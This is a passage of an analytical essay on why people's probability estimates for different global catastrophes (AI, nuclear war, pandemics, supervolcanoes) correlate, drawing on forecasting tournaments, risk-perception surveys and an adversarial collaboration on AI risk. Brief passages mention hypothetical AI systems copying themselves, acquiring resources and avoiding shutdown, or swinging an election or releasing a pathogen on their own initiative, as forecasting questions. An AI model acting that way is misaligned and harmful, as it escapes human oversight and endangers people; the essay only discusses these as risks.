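The comparison is only weak evidence that the most concerned third are biased, because a careful person could reach their estimate of natural catastrophe from published data. But even if they are right about volcanoes, their figure for AI could still be wrong, since a person who gives high figures for everything will be right about some risks by luck.

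### Estimates that human survival makes implausible

The geological record counts against some very high estimates of extinction risk. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to limit how high the natural risk could be. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about 10%. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

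Over 78 years, these limits correspond to extinction probabilities of about 0.56% and 0.09%. The median forecast in Grilo's data, about 0.005%, is well below both. But the 95th percentile is about 1%, so roughly eight participants gave figures that are hard to reconcile with human survival so far, unless people today are much more vulnerable to natural disasters than their ancestors were.

The survival record can show that an estimate is too high, but not that one is too low, because humans would probably have lasted 200,000 years whether the annual risk were one in a million, one in a billion or zero. Finding errors only among pessimists is therefore no evidence that optimists make fewer.

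### Why a natural catastrophe depends on people

Clancy's charge of bias assumes that beliefs about AI are unrelated to beliefs about natural catastrophe. This is true of beliefs about whether a volcano erupts, but not of beliefs about how many people would die afterwards. The number who starve after several bad harvests depends on how much food countries have stored, whether they ban exports, and whether governments can ration supplies and keep order. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile should expect more deaths, and may also expect societies to handle AI badly.

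This belief could account for the entire gap between the thirds. Suppose two people both accept that supereruptions happen every 17,000 years, but one thinks 31% of them would kill more than a tenth of humanity and the other thinks 2% would. They would estimate the risk at 0.14% and 0.01% without disagreeing about geology. Researchers know little about the global effects, so neither view is obviously unreasonable.

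Some natural hazards are dangerous only because of modern technology. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's review *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* says that solar storms posed essentially no risk for most of human history but now threaten power grids, pipelines and satellites. It also describes how a country might mistake an asteroid's explosion for a nuclear attack and start a nuclear war. A person who thinks nuclear war could easily begin by accident therefore has a reason to estimate a slightly higher risk from asteroids too.

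The coping argument shows that the correlation could be reasonable, but no one has shown that the people most concerned about AI had thought about food stocks or export bans when they answered. They might equally have felt that disasters in general were likely and picked a number to match, which would have produced the same estimates for natural catastrophe.

Forecasters could help separate these explanations by estimating both the chance of a supereruption and the chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity. A belief that societies are fragile should raise only the second estimate. If people who worry about AI also gave higher estimates for the eruption itself, that belief could not be the reason, and their temperament or the way they use small numbers would become a more likely explanation. Nearby stellar explosions would provide a similar test, because the Global Catastrophic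 Risk Institute says they would destroy all life on Earth, however well societies were prepared.

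## Does the same pattern appear among other experts and the public?

The correlation in the XPT might appear only among people willing to spend months debating human extinction. Heninger proposed a test that would work for any group, in which researchers ask people several questions that all bear on how badly things will go but aren't obviously connected, and check whether the answers correlate. His examples for climate change were how much 1°C of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon, how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles in the upper atmosphere scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. If the same people gave the gloomier answer to all four, Heninger would suspect that they had first decided how bad the future looked and then answered each question to match.

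Heninger also listed nine questions about AI, including when human-level systems will arrive, how hard it is to teach them good values and how hard it is to govern the research. He suggested picking a gloomy or hopeful answer to each at random, then trying to describe a plausible future that fits those answers. There are 512 possible combinations. If most of them make sense, it would be odd for people's views to cluster around the all-gloomy and all-hopeful ones.

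### The climate survey behind the idea

Heninger wrote the essay after reading *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019), a survey of 723 climate negotiators and scientists. They came from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). The experts who expected the worst global damage, and had the least confidence in current efforts to cut emissions, were more opposed than the others to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space.

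Heninger thought this was backwards, since people who expect a disaster should be more willing to consider unusual remedies. The researchers had expected the same, and Dannenberg says in *The future of geoengineering*, her account of the study, that the result surprised them. She says they found the predicted pattern only when they looked at the damage each expert expected in their own country. Experts who expected severe damage at home were more open to geoengineering.

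A general sense of doom could explain the first result but not the second, because a gloomy person should expect heavy damage both at home and abroad. The damage people expect at home probably depends mostly on where they live, and those in badly exposed countries have more to gain from a quick remedy. Even the first result doesn't require a sense of doom, since someone who thinks the climate reacts badly to disturbance could reasonably expect both severe damage from warming and dangerous side effects from geoengineering. The survey is also a poor guide to general pessimism because all its questions concerned one subject.

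### Three pairs of answers from AI researchers

Heninger then looked at a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by his organisation, AI Impacts. He picked three pairs of questions:

| First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress is ten times faster two years after human-level AI | Year by which human-level AI is 50% likely |
| Chance that AI is vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI | Chance of human-level AI within 20 years |
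| Chance that losing control of AI causes human extinction | Chance of human-level AI within ten years |

None of the pairs looked correlated to him. He was unsure what to make of this, since the researchers might have been using several detailed models of the future or might not have had even a simple one. He also thought a survey of AI safety researchers would be more relevant, because his suspicion was mainly about them.

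Every pair compares a question about when human-level AI will arrive with one about what happens afterwards, and only the third includes a disaster. The check therefore counts against a very broad factor, in which people who expect AI soon also expect it to develop explosively and end badly. The survey data he used did not cover nuclear war, so the check provides little evidence about whether people who fear AI also fear nuclear war. Heninger gave no correlation coefficients, and a weak correlation of about 0.2 is easy to miss by eye.

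### Experts on nuclear war

The largest survey of nuclear specialists collected probabilities, but only about nuclear matters. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a sample of 401 members of the US public.

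The survey can't show whether people who are worried about nuclear war are also worried about AI or pandemics. But the experts and superforecasters also estimated the chances of many other events, some of them welcome, so we can check whether one group consistently gave higher estimates. The table shows some of their median estimates. The first six events are dangers, and the last two are safety measures that governments might take within about three years.

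| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts minus superforecasters (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 1.65 |
| Accidental nuclear detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% | 3.01 |
| India and Pakistan fight, with over 500 deaths in a year, by 2030 | 20% | 6.5% | 1.28 |
| China invades Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% | 0.35 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | 30% | −0.25 |
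| Another new state acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 1% | 5% | −1.65 |
| Nuclear-armed states set up a crisis communications network | 15% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Nuclear-armed states review their safeguards against mistaken use | 15% | 7% | 0.85 |

The experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for most of the dangers, as they did in the XPT. But they also gave higher figures for the two safety measures, and expected them to reduce the risk by more. A group that was simply more pessimistic should have been less hopeful about both. The results fit somewhat better with the idea that experts give higher probabilities to unlikely events, whether good or bad. But that doesn't explain why the superforecasters thought it five times as likely as the experts did that a state other than Iran would join the nuclear powers.

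These figures are again group medians, not individuals' answers, and some groups were small. Only 11 superforecasters answered the questions about Taiwan, and only 14 answered those about India and Pakistan.

Differences in general views on nuclear policy don't seem to explain the gap. Williams and colleagues asked everyone to choose between opposing statements on four disputed issues, such as whether nuclear deterrence is fragile or robust, and found no significant difference between experts' and superforecasters' choices. Experts who considered deterrence fragile gave higher estimates of the probability of a catastrophe than those who considered it robust, while superforecasters showed the opposite pattern. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the samples were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

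### A survey of many risks at once

In 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, collected data suitable for testing for this pattern. For its *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), it asked people at a conference on catastrophic risk for their best guesses about eight dangers before 2100. The median estimates for human extinction were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.5% or less for each of the other three. The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

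The same people estimated every risk, so their answers could show whether some people gave high estimates for all of them. But Sandberg and Bostrom published the estimates for each risk as a separate plot of anonymous dots, so readers can't match a person's estimates across risks. They did list "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism" among the likely influences on the answers.

The overall figure of 19% is an indirect sign of the same pattern. If people's estimates of each risk varied by a factor of ten, roughly as the nuclear experts' did in 2024, and their answers for different risks were unrelated, most people would be far above the median on at least one risk. A typical respondent's largest estimate of the eight would be about 32%, and their estimate for all causes together should be higher still. If each person were instead equally high or low on every risk, the typical respondent would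 give the median answer to each question. Those medians combine to about 16% if the risks are independent, which is close to the reported 19%.

The clue is weak, however. If the estimates varied by a factor of only three, a typical person's largest estimate would be about 11% even with no correlation, which is compatible with an overall figure of 19%. People also tend to give a total a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts. Sandberg and Bostrom warned of this "unpacking bias", which could have kept the overall figure low whether or not the separate answers were correlated.

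### Ratings of everyday and technological dangers

Psychologists have much more data on people who rated several dangers, although most of these ratings are not probabilities. In several of Sjöberg's studies, a person's "general risk sensitivity", the average of their ratings of other risks, strongly predicted their rating of a particular risk. For *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (1998) asked 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, to rate 51 technological and environmental risks from 0 ("non-existent") to 100 ("extremely large").

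He then tried to predict each person's rating of one risk from other facts about them. On average, trust in officials explained 2.6% of the variance, political attitudes 2.7%, and cultural worldviews, such as how egalitarian or individualist a person was, 3.4%. He next combined trust with three other measures: the person's average rating of the other 50 risks, their average concern about other social problems, and their dissatisfaction with various things in everyday life. Together, the four explained 47.9%.

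Sjöberg does not separate the contributions of the three added measures, but he considered a person's general level of ratings across risks and social problems the most important. Everyday dissatisfaction was only weakly related to the risk ratings. If nearly all of the contribution came from the average of the other risks, ratings of a typical pair of risks must have correlated at a little under 0.5, because averaging 50 ratings cancels out most of what is specific to each risk and leaves mainly the person's general level.

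When people have strong views about one hazard, a general tendency to rate risks as high or low need not be the main influence on how they rate it. In *Explaining Individual Risk Perception*, Sjöberg (2004) studied 2,523 people in municipalities that were debating whether to accept nuclear waste. The tendency to amplify or play down all risks was one of four main factors, along with a specific fear of radiation, attitude to nuclear power and how severe people thought the consequences would be. Together they accounted for about 65% of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear waste. Sjöberg also found twice as many extreme deniers of risk as extreme alarmists, so explanations of why people differ have to account for unusually low ratings as well as high ones.

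The same tendency appears in a larger survey covering more varied dangers. In *Measuring Subjective Risk Perception as a Latent Construct*, Saal and Puustinen (2023) studied 3,050 Finns who rated how likely they were to experience 14 dangers in their own lives, on a scale from 1 to 4. The dangers included fires, traffic accidents, violence, pandemics, a nuclear power disaster and a war against Finland. A single factor accounted for 43.9% of the variance, and every danger loaded positively on it, from 0.48 for workplace accidents to 0.72 for violence.

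The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.33 between ratings of war (loading 0.56) and a pandemic (0.58), and of 0.52 between violence and fire. The average implied correlation across all 91 pairs is 0.39. This is slightly lower than in the Californian sample, but the Finnish list was more varied, and the survey took place in autumn 2020, when nearly everyone had reason to rate a pandemic as likely.

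The Finns' sex, age, occupation, employment, experience of fires and work in the emergency services together explained only 5.4% of the variance in their general level. Women scored higher than men in Saal and Puustinen's tables, although the paper's abstract states the opposite. People who had experienced a fire also scored higher, but fire was one of the 14 dangers, so their higher scores may partly reflect a reasonable judgment about fire alone.

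### Why ratings are weaker evidence

Two people who both see a 5% chance of a serious accident may rate the risk differently on a scale, one choosing 2 out of 4 and the other 3. If they do this for every danger, the second will look more worried about everything. If people's opinions about different dangers were unrelated, but habits of ticking high or low made up 39% of the variance in each rating, every pair of ratings would correlate at 0.39, which was the average correlation in Finland. Sjöberg allowed for this possibility, attributing the strongest predictors in California to "scale use or sensitivity".

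Saal and Puustinen tried to rule out a similar bias, the tendency to answer "yes" or "likely" regardless of the question. They fitted a second factor to see whether it raised all 14 ratings together. It raised some and lowered others, so they concluded that the bias was not a major concern. But their first factor would already include this bias, because a higher rating meant more danger on all 14 questions. To separate the bias from pessimism, researchers need some questions that a worried person would rate low, such as how likely the authorities are to prevent a disaster. Someone who gives high ratings out of habit would rate those high too.

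The second factor may be informative, although Saal and Puustinen treat it as a statistical artefact. It separated fires, traffic accidents and workplace accidents from social polarisation and "hybrid threats", which combine several forms of hostile action. Some Finns may therefore have been relatively more worried about their own safety and others about society, apart from any difference in how worried they were overall.

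A study of consumer products offers weak evidence that some people give high ratings to good and bad things alike. Jenkins, Lachlan and Osman (2024), in *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception*, asked 973 people to rate products on characteristics such as usefulness, severity of harm and worry. Women, parents, younger people and those more inclined to take risks gave higher ratings on both benefits and dread. Jenkins and colleagues explain this as a trade-off: people accept a danger because the product is useful to them. But these groups could also have rated both highly because they used the upper end of the scale more.

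They also note that earlier studies found only weak correlations between perceived risk and personal traits, including risk sensitivity. Sjöberg's 47.9% may differ because he measured sensitivity through ratings of other risks on the same scale, which a separate personality questionnaire would not share. In his data, the measures based on other kinds of question each explained less than 4%. This suggests that people's habits in using the rating scale contribute to the correlations between ratings, though questions about politics or trust could also be poor measures of a real sensitivity to danger.

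Describing probabilities in words doesn't solve the problem. Williams and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Those two probabilities are 2.77 apart in log-odds, which is more than the gap between the invented forecasters Ana and Ben on any risk.

Probabilities are better evidence because 5% means the same thing whoever writes it, and a reader can compare it with historical frequencies or with the person's other answers. In the nuclear survey, for example, some people said that the chance of a catastrophe would be lower if a certain event occurred and also lower if it didn't, which is impossible. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one such answer from 50 of the 151 participants. No one could catch such a mistake in ticks from 1 to 4. Still, a correlation between probabilities may partly reflect how readily people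 write small numbers.

### Expecting the end of the world

Some people have a general belief that the world will end, which could affect how they see every particular hazard. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet and colleagues report six pilot studies with 2,079 people and a main study with 1,409. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, nearly a third of the US national sample in the main study said the world would end within their lifetime.

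According to Particle's *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America*, Billet's team found that people who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. This is the closest parallel among the public to the XPT's finding, because these five kinds of risk have little else in common.

It is unclear which belief influences the other, though. People might judge many dangers to be serious because they expect the world to end, or they might expect it to end because they judge each danger to be serious. Religious teaching or political news could also affect both beliefs.

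The researchers also distinguished beliefs by how close people thought the end was, whether humans or God would cause it, how much control they felt they had, and whether they saw it as good or bad. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* reports that earlier studies had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. A single "doom" score would group someone who fears a nuclear war with someone who looks forward to divine judgment, although they might give very different estimates of the risk from AI or a pandemic.

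### Where the pattern holds and where it is missing

The pattern also appears among people who don't study human extinction. When people judge several dangers on the same scale, those who rate one highly tend to rate the others highly too. The correlations are typically about 0.4 to 0.5 among Californian churchgoers and the Finnish public, and the American study of end-of-the-world beliefs suggests the same. These correlations probably overstate how closely people's opinions about different dangers are related, because some people tend to choose high or low ratings whatever the question. Most of the dangers were also far smaller than a global catastrophe.

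The pattern is weak or absent when the questions are not about the size of a danger. Machine learning researchers who expected human-level AI soon did not seem to give a higher chance of extinction, and climate experts who expected severe damage in their own countries were more open to geoengineering. The nuclear experts gave higher figures for war, but not for the spread of nuclear weapons. People who give high risk estimates therefore don't seem to be pessimistic about every question about the future.

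Little evidence outside the XPT covers the most relevant case, in which the same people give probabilities for several unconnected global catastrophes. ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project that could help, with nationally representative surveys of how the public sees supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The US National Science Foundation is funding the project until April 2028.

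## Could the shared level rest on reasonable beliefs about the world?

A person could have good reasons to give high estimates for every disaster. They might think that one danger makes another more likely, or count the same event under two headings, or believe that societies cope badly with shocks of any kind. Each of these would make people's estimates correlate without anyone being biased, but each would produce a different pattern of correlations.

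### How one danger can lead to another

The link between AI and bioweapons could greatly affect people's estimates. Suppose two forecasters agree that a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 10% likely if AI becomes very good at designing pathogens and 2% likely if it doesn't. They also agree that an AI catastrophe is 20% likely if AI becomes that capable and 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely AI is to become that capable. The first says 80% and the second says 20%. The first should then estimate a 16.2% chance of an AI catastrophe and an 8.4% chance of a pandemic, while the second should estimate 4.8% and 3.6%.

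Many XPT participants had links like this in mind. Hadshar lists the ways they thought AI might cause a catastrophe, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. AI could also make nuclear war more likely without launching any weapons. For instance, if it helped one country find another's missile submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be quicker to launch.

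War could in turn make AI more dangerous. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a war between major powers might prompt a crash programme to improve AI, like the Manhattan Project, and that the resulting systems might increase the risk from biological weapons.

However, high expectations of AI can also lower a person's estimate for pandemics. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy estimated how likely XPT participants thought engineered pandemics would be in a world that AI had not transformed and where humans had not gone extinct. He calculated that the experts saw a 30.1% chance of transformation or extinction by 2100, compared with 3.65% for the superforecasters, and assumed that no engineered pandemic would happen in those cases. Excluding those cases raises the experts' median estimate for an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100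 from 10.25% to 14.62%, and the superforecasters' from 4% to 4.16%.

Clancy's assumption is too strong, because a pandemic could strike before AI transforms the world. But it shows that AI could lower the risk of pandemics as well as raise it. Someone who expects this transformation by 2050 should worry more about pathogens before then and perhaps less afterwards, so the overall effect on their estimate for 2100 isn't obvious.

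If views about AI were the only thing connecting estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, those estimates should correlate only weakly. In a simple linear model where views about AI correlate at 0.6 with each of them, they would correlate at 0.36 with each other. This correlation should also nearly vanish among people who agree about AI. An analyst could check this roughly by comparing participants who gave similar AI estimates. If those who were more worried about nuclear war were still more worried about pandemics, the participants probably differed in some broader way. Links through AI also can't easily explain why people worried about AI gave higher estimates for natural catastrophes.

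### Counting one event under two headings

If terrorists use AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion people, a forecaster could reasonably count this as an AI catastrophe, an engineered pandemic or both. Suppose two people disagree only about the chance of such an attack, which one puts at 6% and the other at 0.5%. Both put the chance of any other AI catastrophe at 2% and of any other engineered pandemic at 1%. For simplicity, assume that at most one of these disasters can happen.

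| How they count an AI-designed pandemic | More worried person: AI, pandemic | Less worried person: AI, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Under both headings | 8%, 7% | 2.5%, 1.5% |
| Only as an AI catastrophe | 8%, 1% | 2.5%, 1% |
| Only as a pandemic | 2%, 7% | 2%, 1.5% |

The more worried person looks generally pessimistic when the two people count the attack under both headings. If they count it under only one, they disagree about that risk and agree exactly about the other, although neither has changed their mind.

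In Hadshar's wording, the XPT asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction". The word "cause" could cover an AI system that releases a pathogen on its own initiative, and perhaps one that merely answers a terrorist's questions. Participants named bioweapons and nuclear weapons as ways AI might kill people, so some evidently counted disasters involving these weapons as AI catastrophes. They may have counted the same disasters again when they estimated the risks from pathogens and nuclear war.

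The organisers used a separate survey after the tournament to ask about pathogens that would kill more than 10% of humanity or cause extinction, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Participants answering weeks or months after they first considered AI might not have noticed that they were counting the same disaster twice.

Some questionnaires make the overlap explicit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a prompt that asked language models about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by future AI advances. The prompt's categories of AI risk included bioterrorism using AI-designed pathogens and automated warfare in which accidents get out of control. A person who answered that question and then gave separate figures for pandemics and war would almost have to count some disasters twice.

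Heavy double-counting should make the separate estimates add up to more than the total. If the more worried person in the table counted the attack under both headings, they would give 8% for AI and 7% for pandemics, which add up to 15%, but they should put the chance of either at only 9%. Forecasters in the XPT estimated total risk separately. The superforecasters' medians for biological, AI, nuclear and natural catastrophes by 2100 add up to 7.98%, which is less than their median of 9.05% for all catastrophes. For extinction, the separate medians add up to 0.47%, and the median for the total is 1%.

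These totals show no sign of heavy double-counting, but a moderate amount could easily go unnoticed because the total covers causes missing from the sum, such as climate change. Also, when a few people give very high answers, the medians for separate risks usually add up to less than the median total. Comparing each participant's total with the sum of their own estimates would be a better test. In any case, a shared heading can't link estimates for AI with those for asteroids, or estimates for nuclear war with those for natural pandemics.

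### What a belief in a fragile world would do

A broader explanation, which Karger suggested for the XPT's correlation, is that people disagree about how fragile the world is. The examples he gave Rodriguez and Harris were whether regulation usually works and whether countries can coordinate on complex problems.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose the world is either fragile or resilient and nobody knows which. In a fragile world, the chance of a catastrophe this century is 20% for AI and 10% for nuclear war. In a resilient one, it is 1% for AI and 0.5% for nuclear war. Everyone accepts these figures and averages them, weighted by how likely they think each kind of world is. Someone who is 90% sure the world is fragile should put the AI risk at 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1%, or 18.1%.

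| Confidence that the world is fragile | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.1% | 9.05% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 5.25% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.45% |

Everyone's nuclear estimate is exactly half their AI estimate, so the two correlate perfectly, however many people we add. The most and least worried people in the table differ by 2.00 in log-odds for AI and 1.91 for nuclear war. An analyst who knew only their answers would find a large person effect and a very small risk-specific part, even though nobody in the example is biased, gloomy or careless with numbers.

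The correlation would appear even if neither disaster made the other more likely within either kind of world. A nuclear catastrophe would still be evidence that the world is fragile, and therefore that an AI catastrophe is more likely. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the world is fragile should raise that to 69% after a nuclear catastrophe, and raise their estimate for an AI catastrophe from 2.9% to about 14%.

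Real people would also disagree about AI and nuclear weapons themselves, which would bring the correlation below 1. Beliefs about fragility can produce very large gaps between people only if some of them are extremely confident about whether the world is fragile. With the figures above, everyone's estimate for AI would have to fall between 1% and 20%. Even if AI posed no risk in a resilient world, a person who gave AI 0.1% would have to put the chance that the world is fragile at no more than 0.5%.

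### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

That 0.1% was the starting median among the 11 sceptics in the institute's follow-up to the XPT. The follow-up ran in April and May 2023 and also had 11 concerned participants. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

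The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given low estimates in the XPT. To find the concerned group, the institute asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement to recommend experts. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

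Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed. One was that people had not engaged seriously or had misunderstood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no reason to think another thousand hours would have produced agreement.

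Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. The best short-run question participants considered for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

The report works through this question for two participants under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to only 0.22%, widening the gap. If it didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would hardly change. They thought METR was more likely not to find them, so on average they expected the gap to shrink, but only by about one percentage point.

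Several surprises together might change people's minds more than any single one, but the study didn't measure this. People may also be poor at predicting how they will react. The concerned participants often said new policies would hardly change their estimates, but a few lowered their estimates substantially during the project because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

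The third hypothesis, that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. These estimates may be closer partly because they covered a wider range of outcomes, including halving the population and making most people's lives miserable. But the sceptics also expected the danger to arrive much later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

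Many of the sceptics thought that large changes would take much longer, but they did not think that humanity would handle AI well indefinitely. Their longer timelines would reduce their estimates for 2100 even if they did not see the world as permanently resilient, which fits poorly with a simple version of the fragility explanation.

### Evidence of different worldviews

The fourth hypothesis was that the groups had different worldviews, which would affect their judgments about much more than AI. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the continents.

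The groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics thought that reality was usually too complicated for such arguments to predict. Sceptics often said that AI was unlikely to kill everyone because many things would have to go wrong. Some concerned participants used similar reasoning to conclude that people were unlikely to survive, because many things would have to go right.

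These two arguments can lead to opposite estimates even when people agree on how likely each step is. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 3% when extinction requires five failures and about 97% when survival requires five successes. Someone who habitually thinks of survival as the outcome that needs explaining would therefore tend to give high estimates for many disasters.

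The participants disagreed about institutions too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave a 20% chance, and the concerned group a 4% chance, that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of coordinated decisions or high costs. This is probably the study's clearest numerical sign that the concerned group had less faith in society's ability to restrain a dangerous technology, though the estimates also include cases where cost alone limits use.

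The groups also said different events would change their minds. For the sceptics, two of the three most informative questions were whether a panel of superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of killing everyone by 2100, and whether AI would secretly or openly swing a democratic election on its own initiative. Karger took this to mean that the sceptics saw the world as resilient and wanted evidence that something could overcome that resilience. For the concerned group, a war between major powers was among the most informative events. He thought this might reflect their beliefs about how unstable the world is.

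Participants also paid much more attention to people like themselves. For the concerned group, one of the most informative developments would be learning whether several leading AI safety researchers had halved their own estimates. The typical sceptic said this would make no difference. Rosenberg and colleagues took this as evidence that the disagreement went beyond facts about AI, since the groups did not trust each other's reasoning. But a sceptic might distrust these researchers only on AI and defer to them on other subjects.

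The evidence for different worldviews is suggestive but thin. It comes mostly from what participants wrote in discussions and surveys, and the researchers say a detailed analysis of worldviews was beyond the project's scope. They also chose participants for their extreme views on AI, so the groups may differ in many ways that don't affect most people's estimates.

The study provides even less evidence on whether the same beliefs raise estimates for other disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main drivers of disagreement. Two are specific to AI: when it will far surpass humans and how often it will develop dangerous goals. The other two, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society will respond to danger, could plausibly also affect estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

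The concerned group thought that if AI became powerful and did not cause extinction, people's lives would probably be very good, while the sceptics were less hopeful. Like the XPT experts' higher forecasts for explosive economic growth, this looks more like an expectation of rapid change than a general belief that things go badly.

### Asking about the Cold War

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he hoped to investigate these worldviews by asking people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. He thought those most worried about AI might believe it came very close, while those least worried might think a catastrophe was never likely. The question is useful because the answer can't depend on how fast AI will improve. If people's answers predicted their AI estimates, something broader than AI would have to connect the two.

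The results would still be ambiguous. Someone who believes institutions are fragile should think the Cold War nearly ended in disaster, but someone who is simply anxious might think so too. Researchers would need to ask for reasons as well as a number. For example, they could ask how likely an officer was to pass on a false warning of an attack, and how likely leaders were to launch missiles after receiving one. A person who had thought about institutions should have a fairly consistent view of where the safeguards were weak.

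Williams and colleagues asked something similar about the present in their nuclear survey, and found no clear link in their small samples between considering deterrence fragile and expecting a nuclear catastrophe. If believing in fragility doesn't clearly predict estimates for nuclear war, we should be cautious about using it to explain estimates for AI. On the other hand, a person could think deterrence is fragile but expect societies to cope well with most other dangers.

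### How to tell a belief from a mood

In the calculation above, the two people who gave 18.1% and 2.9% for AI would agree if they knew which kind of world they lived in. Researchers could use this to test whether such gaps come from beliefs about fragility or from general gloom. They could ask people to suppose that governments respond quickly and competently to warnings, and then to estimate each risk again. If different views of institutions explain the original gap, it should shrink a great deal for every risk that depends on institutions. People who are merely gloomy would probably still give higher estimates than others.

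News about how well institutions work should also affect estimates for several risks at once. Suppose that governments badly mishandle a moderate epidemic, and that everyone thinks this is three times as likely in a fragile world as in a resilient one. A person who was 10% sure that the world is fragile should now be 25% sure, which would raise their AI estimate from 2.9% to 5.75% and double their nuclear estimate. Someone who was already 90% sure should become about 96% sure, which would raise their AI estimate only from 18.1% to 19.3%. Bad news might also make an anxious person more worried about everything, but if anxiety were the cause, there would be no reason to expect the least worried people to change their estimates the most.

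The adversarial collaboration provides a little evidence of this kind. Of the 11 concerned participants, six lowered their AI estimates, and three of those six gave the policy response as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination to slow AI research now seemed more likely. So these participants' estimates depended on what they believed about institutions. If those beliefs were about institutions in general, the same people should also have become slightly less worried about pandemics and nuclear war. Their other estimates should have stayed the same if they had learned only that governments were paying attention to AI.

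Beliefs and temperament may be hard to separate completely, because a person's temperament could influence which beliefs they find convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why some people trust theoretical arguments and others look to past rates of change, but they suggest a mixture of knowledge, professional training, personality and social incentives. An anxious person might read about near-accidents with nuclear weapons, conclude that institutions are unreliable, and apply that conclusion carefully to every other risk. Their estimates would pass all the tests above, even though anxiety had led them to the belief.

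### Why a reasoned belief can still be wrong

The people in the fragile-world calculation all reason correctly, but some of them must be badly wrong about the risks. If the world is resilient, the person who is 90% sure of fragility overestimates both risks by a factor of 18. If the world is fragile, the person who is only 10% sure of it underestimates both by a factor of about seven. All of a person's estimates depend on the same belief, so a mistake in that belief affects them all.

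A person's high estimate for nuclear war therefore does little to confirm their high estimate for AI, because both could follow from a single opinion about institutions. Someone who gives high estimates for ten disasters may be relying on a single piece of evidence for all of them.

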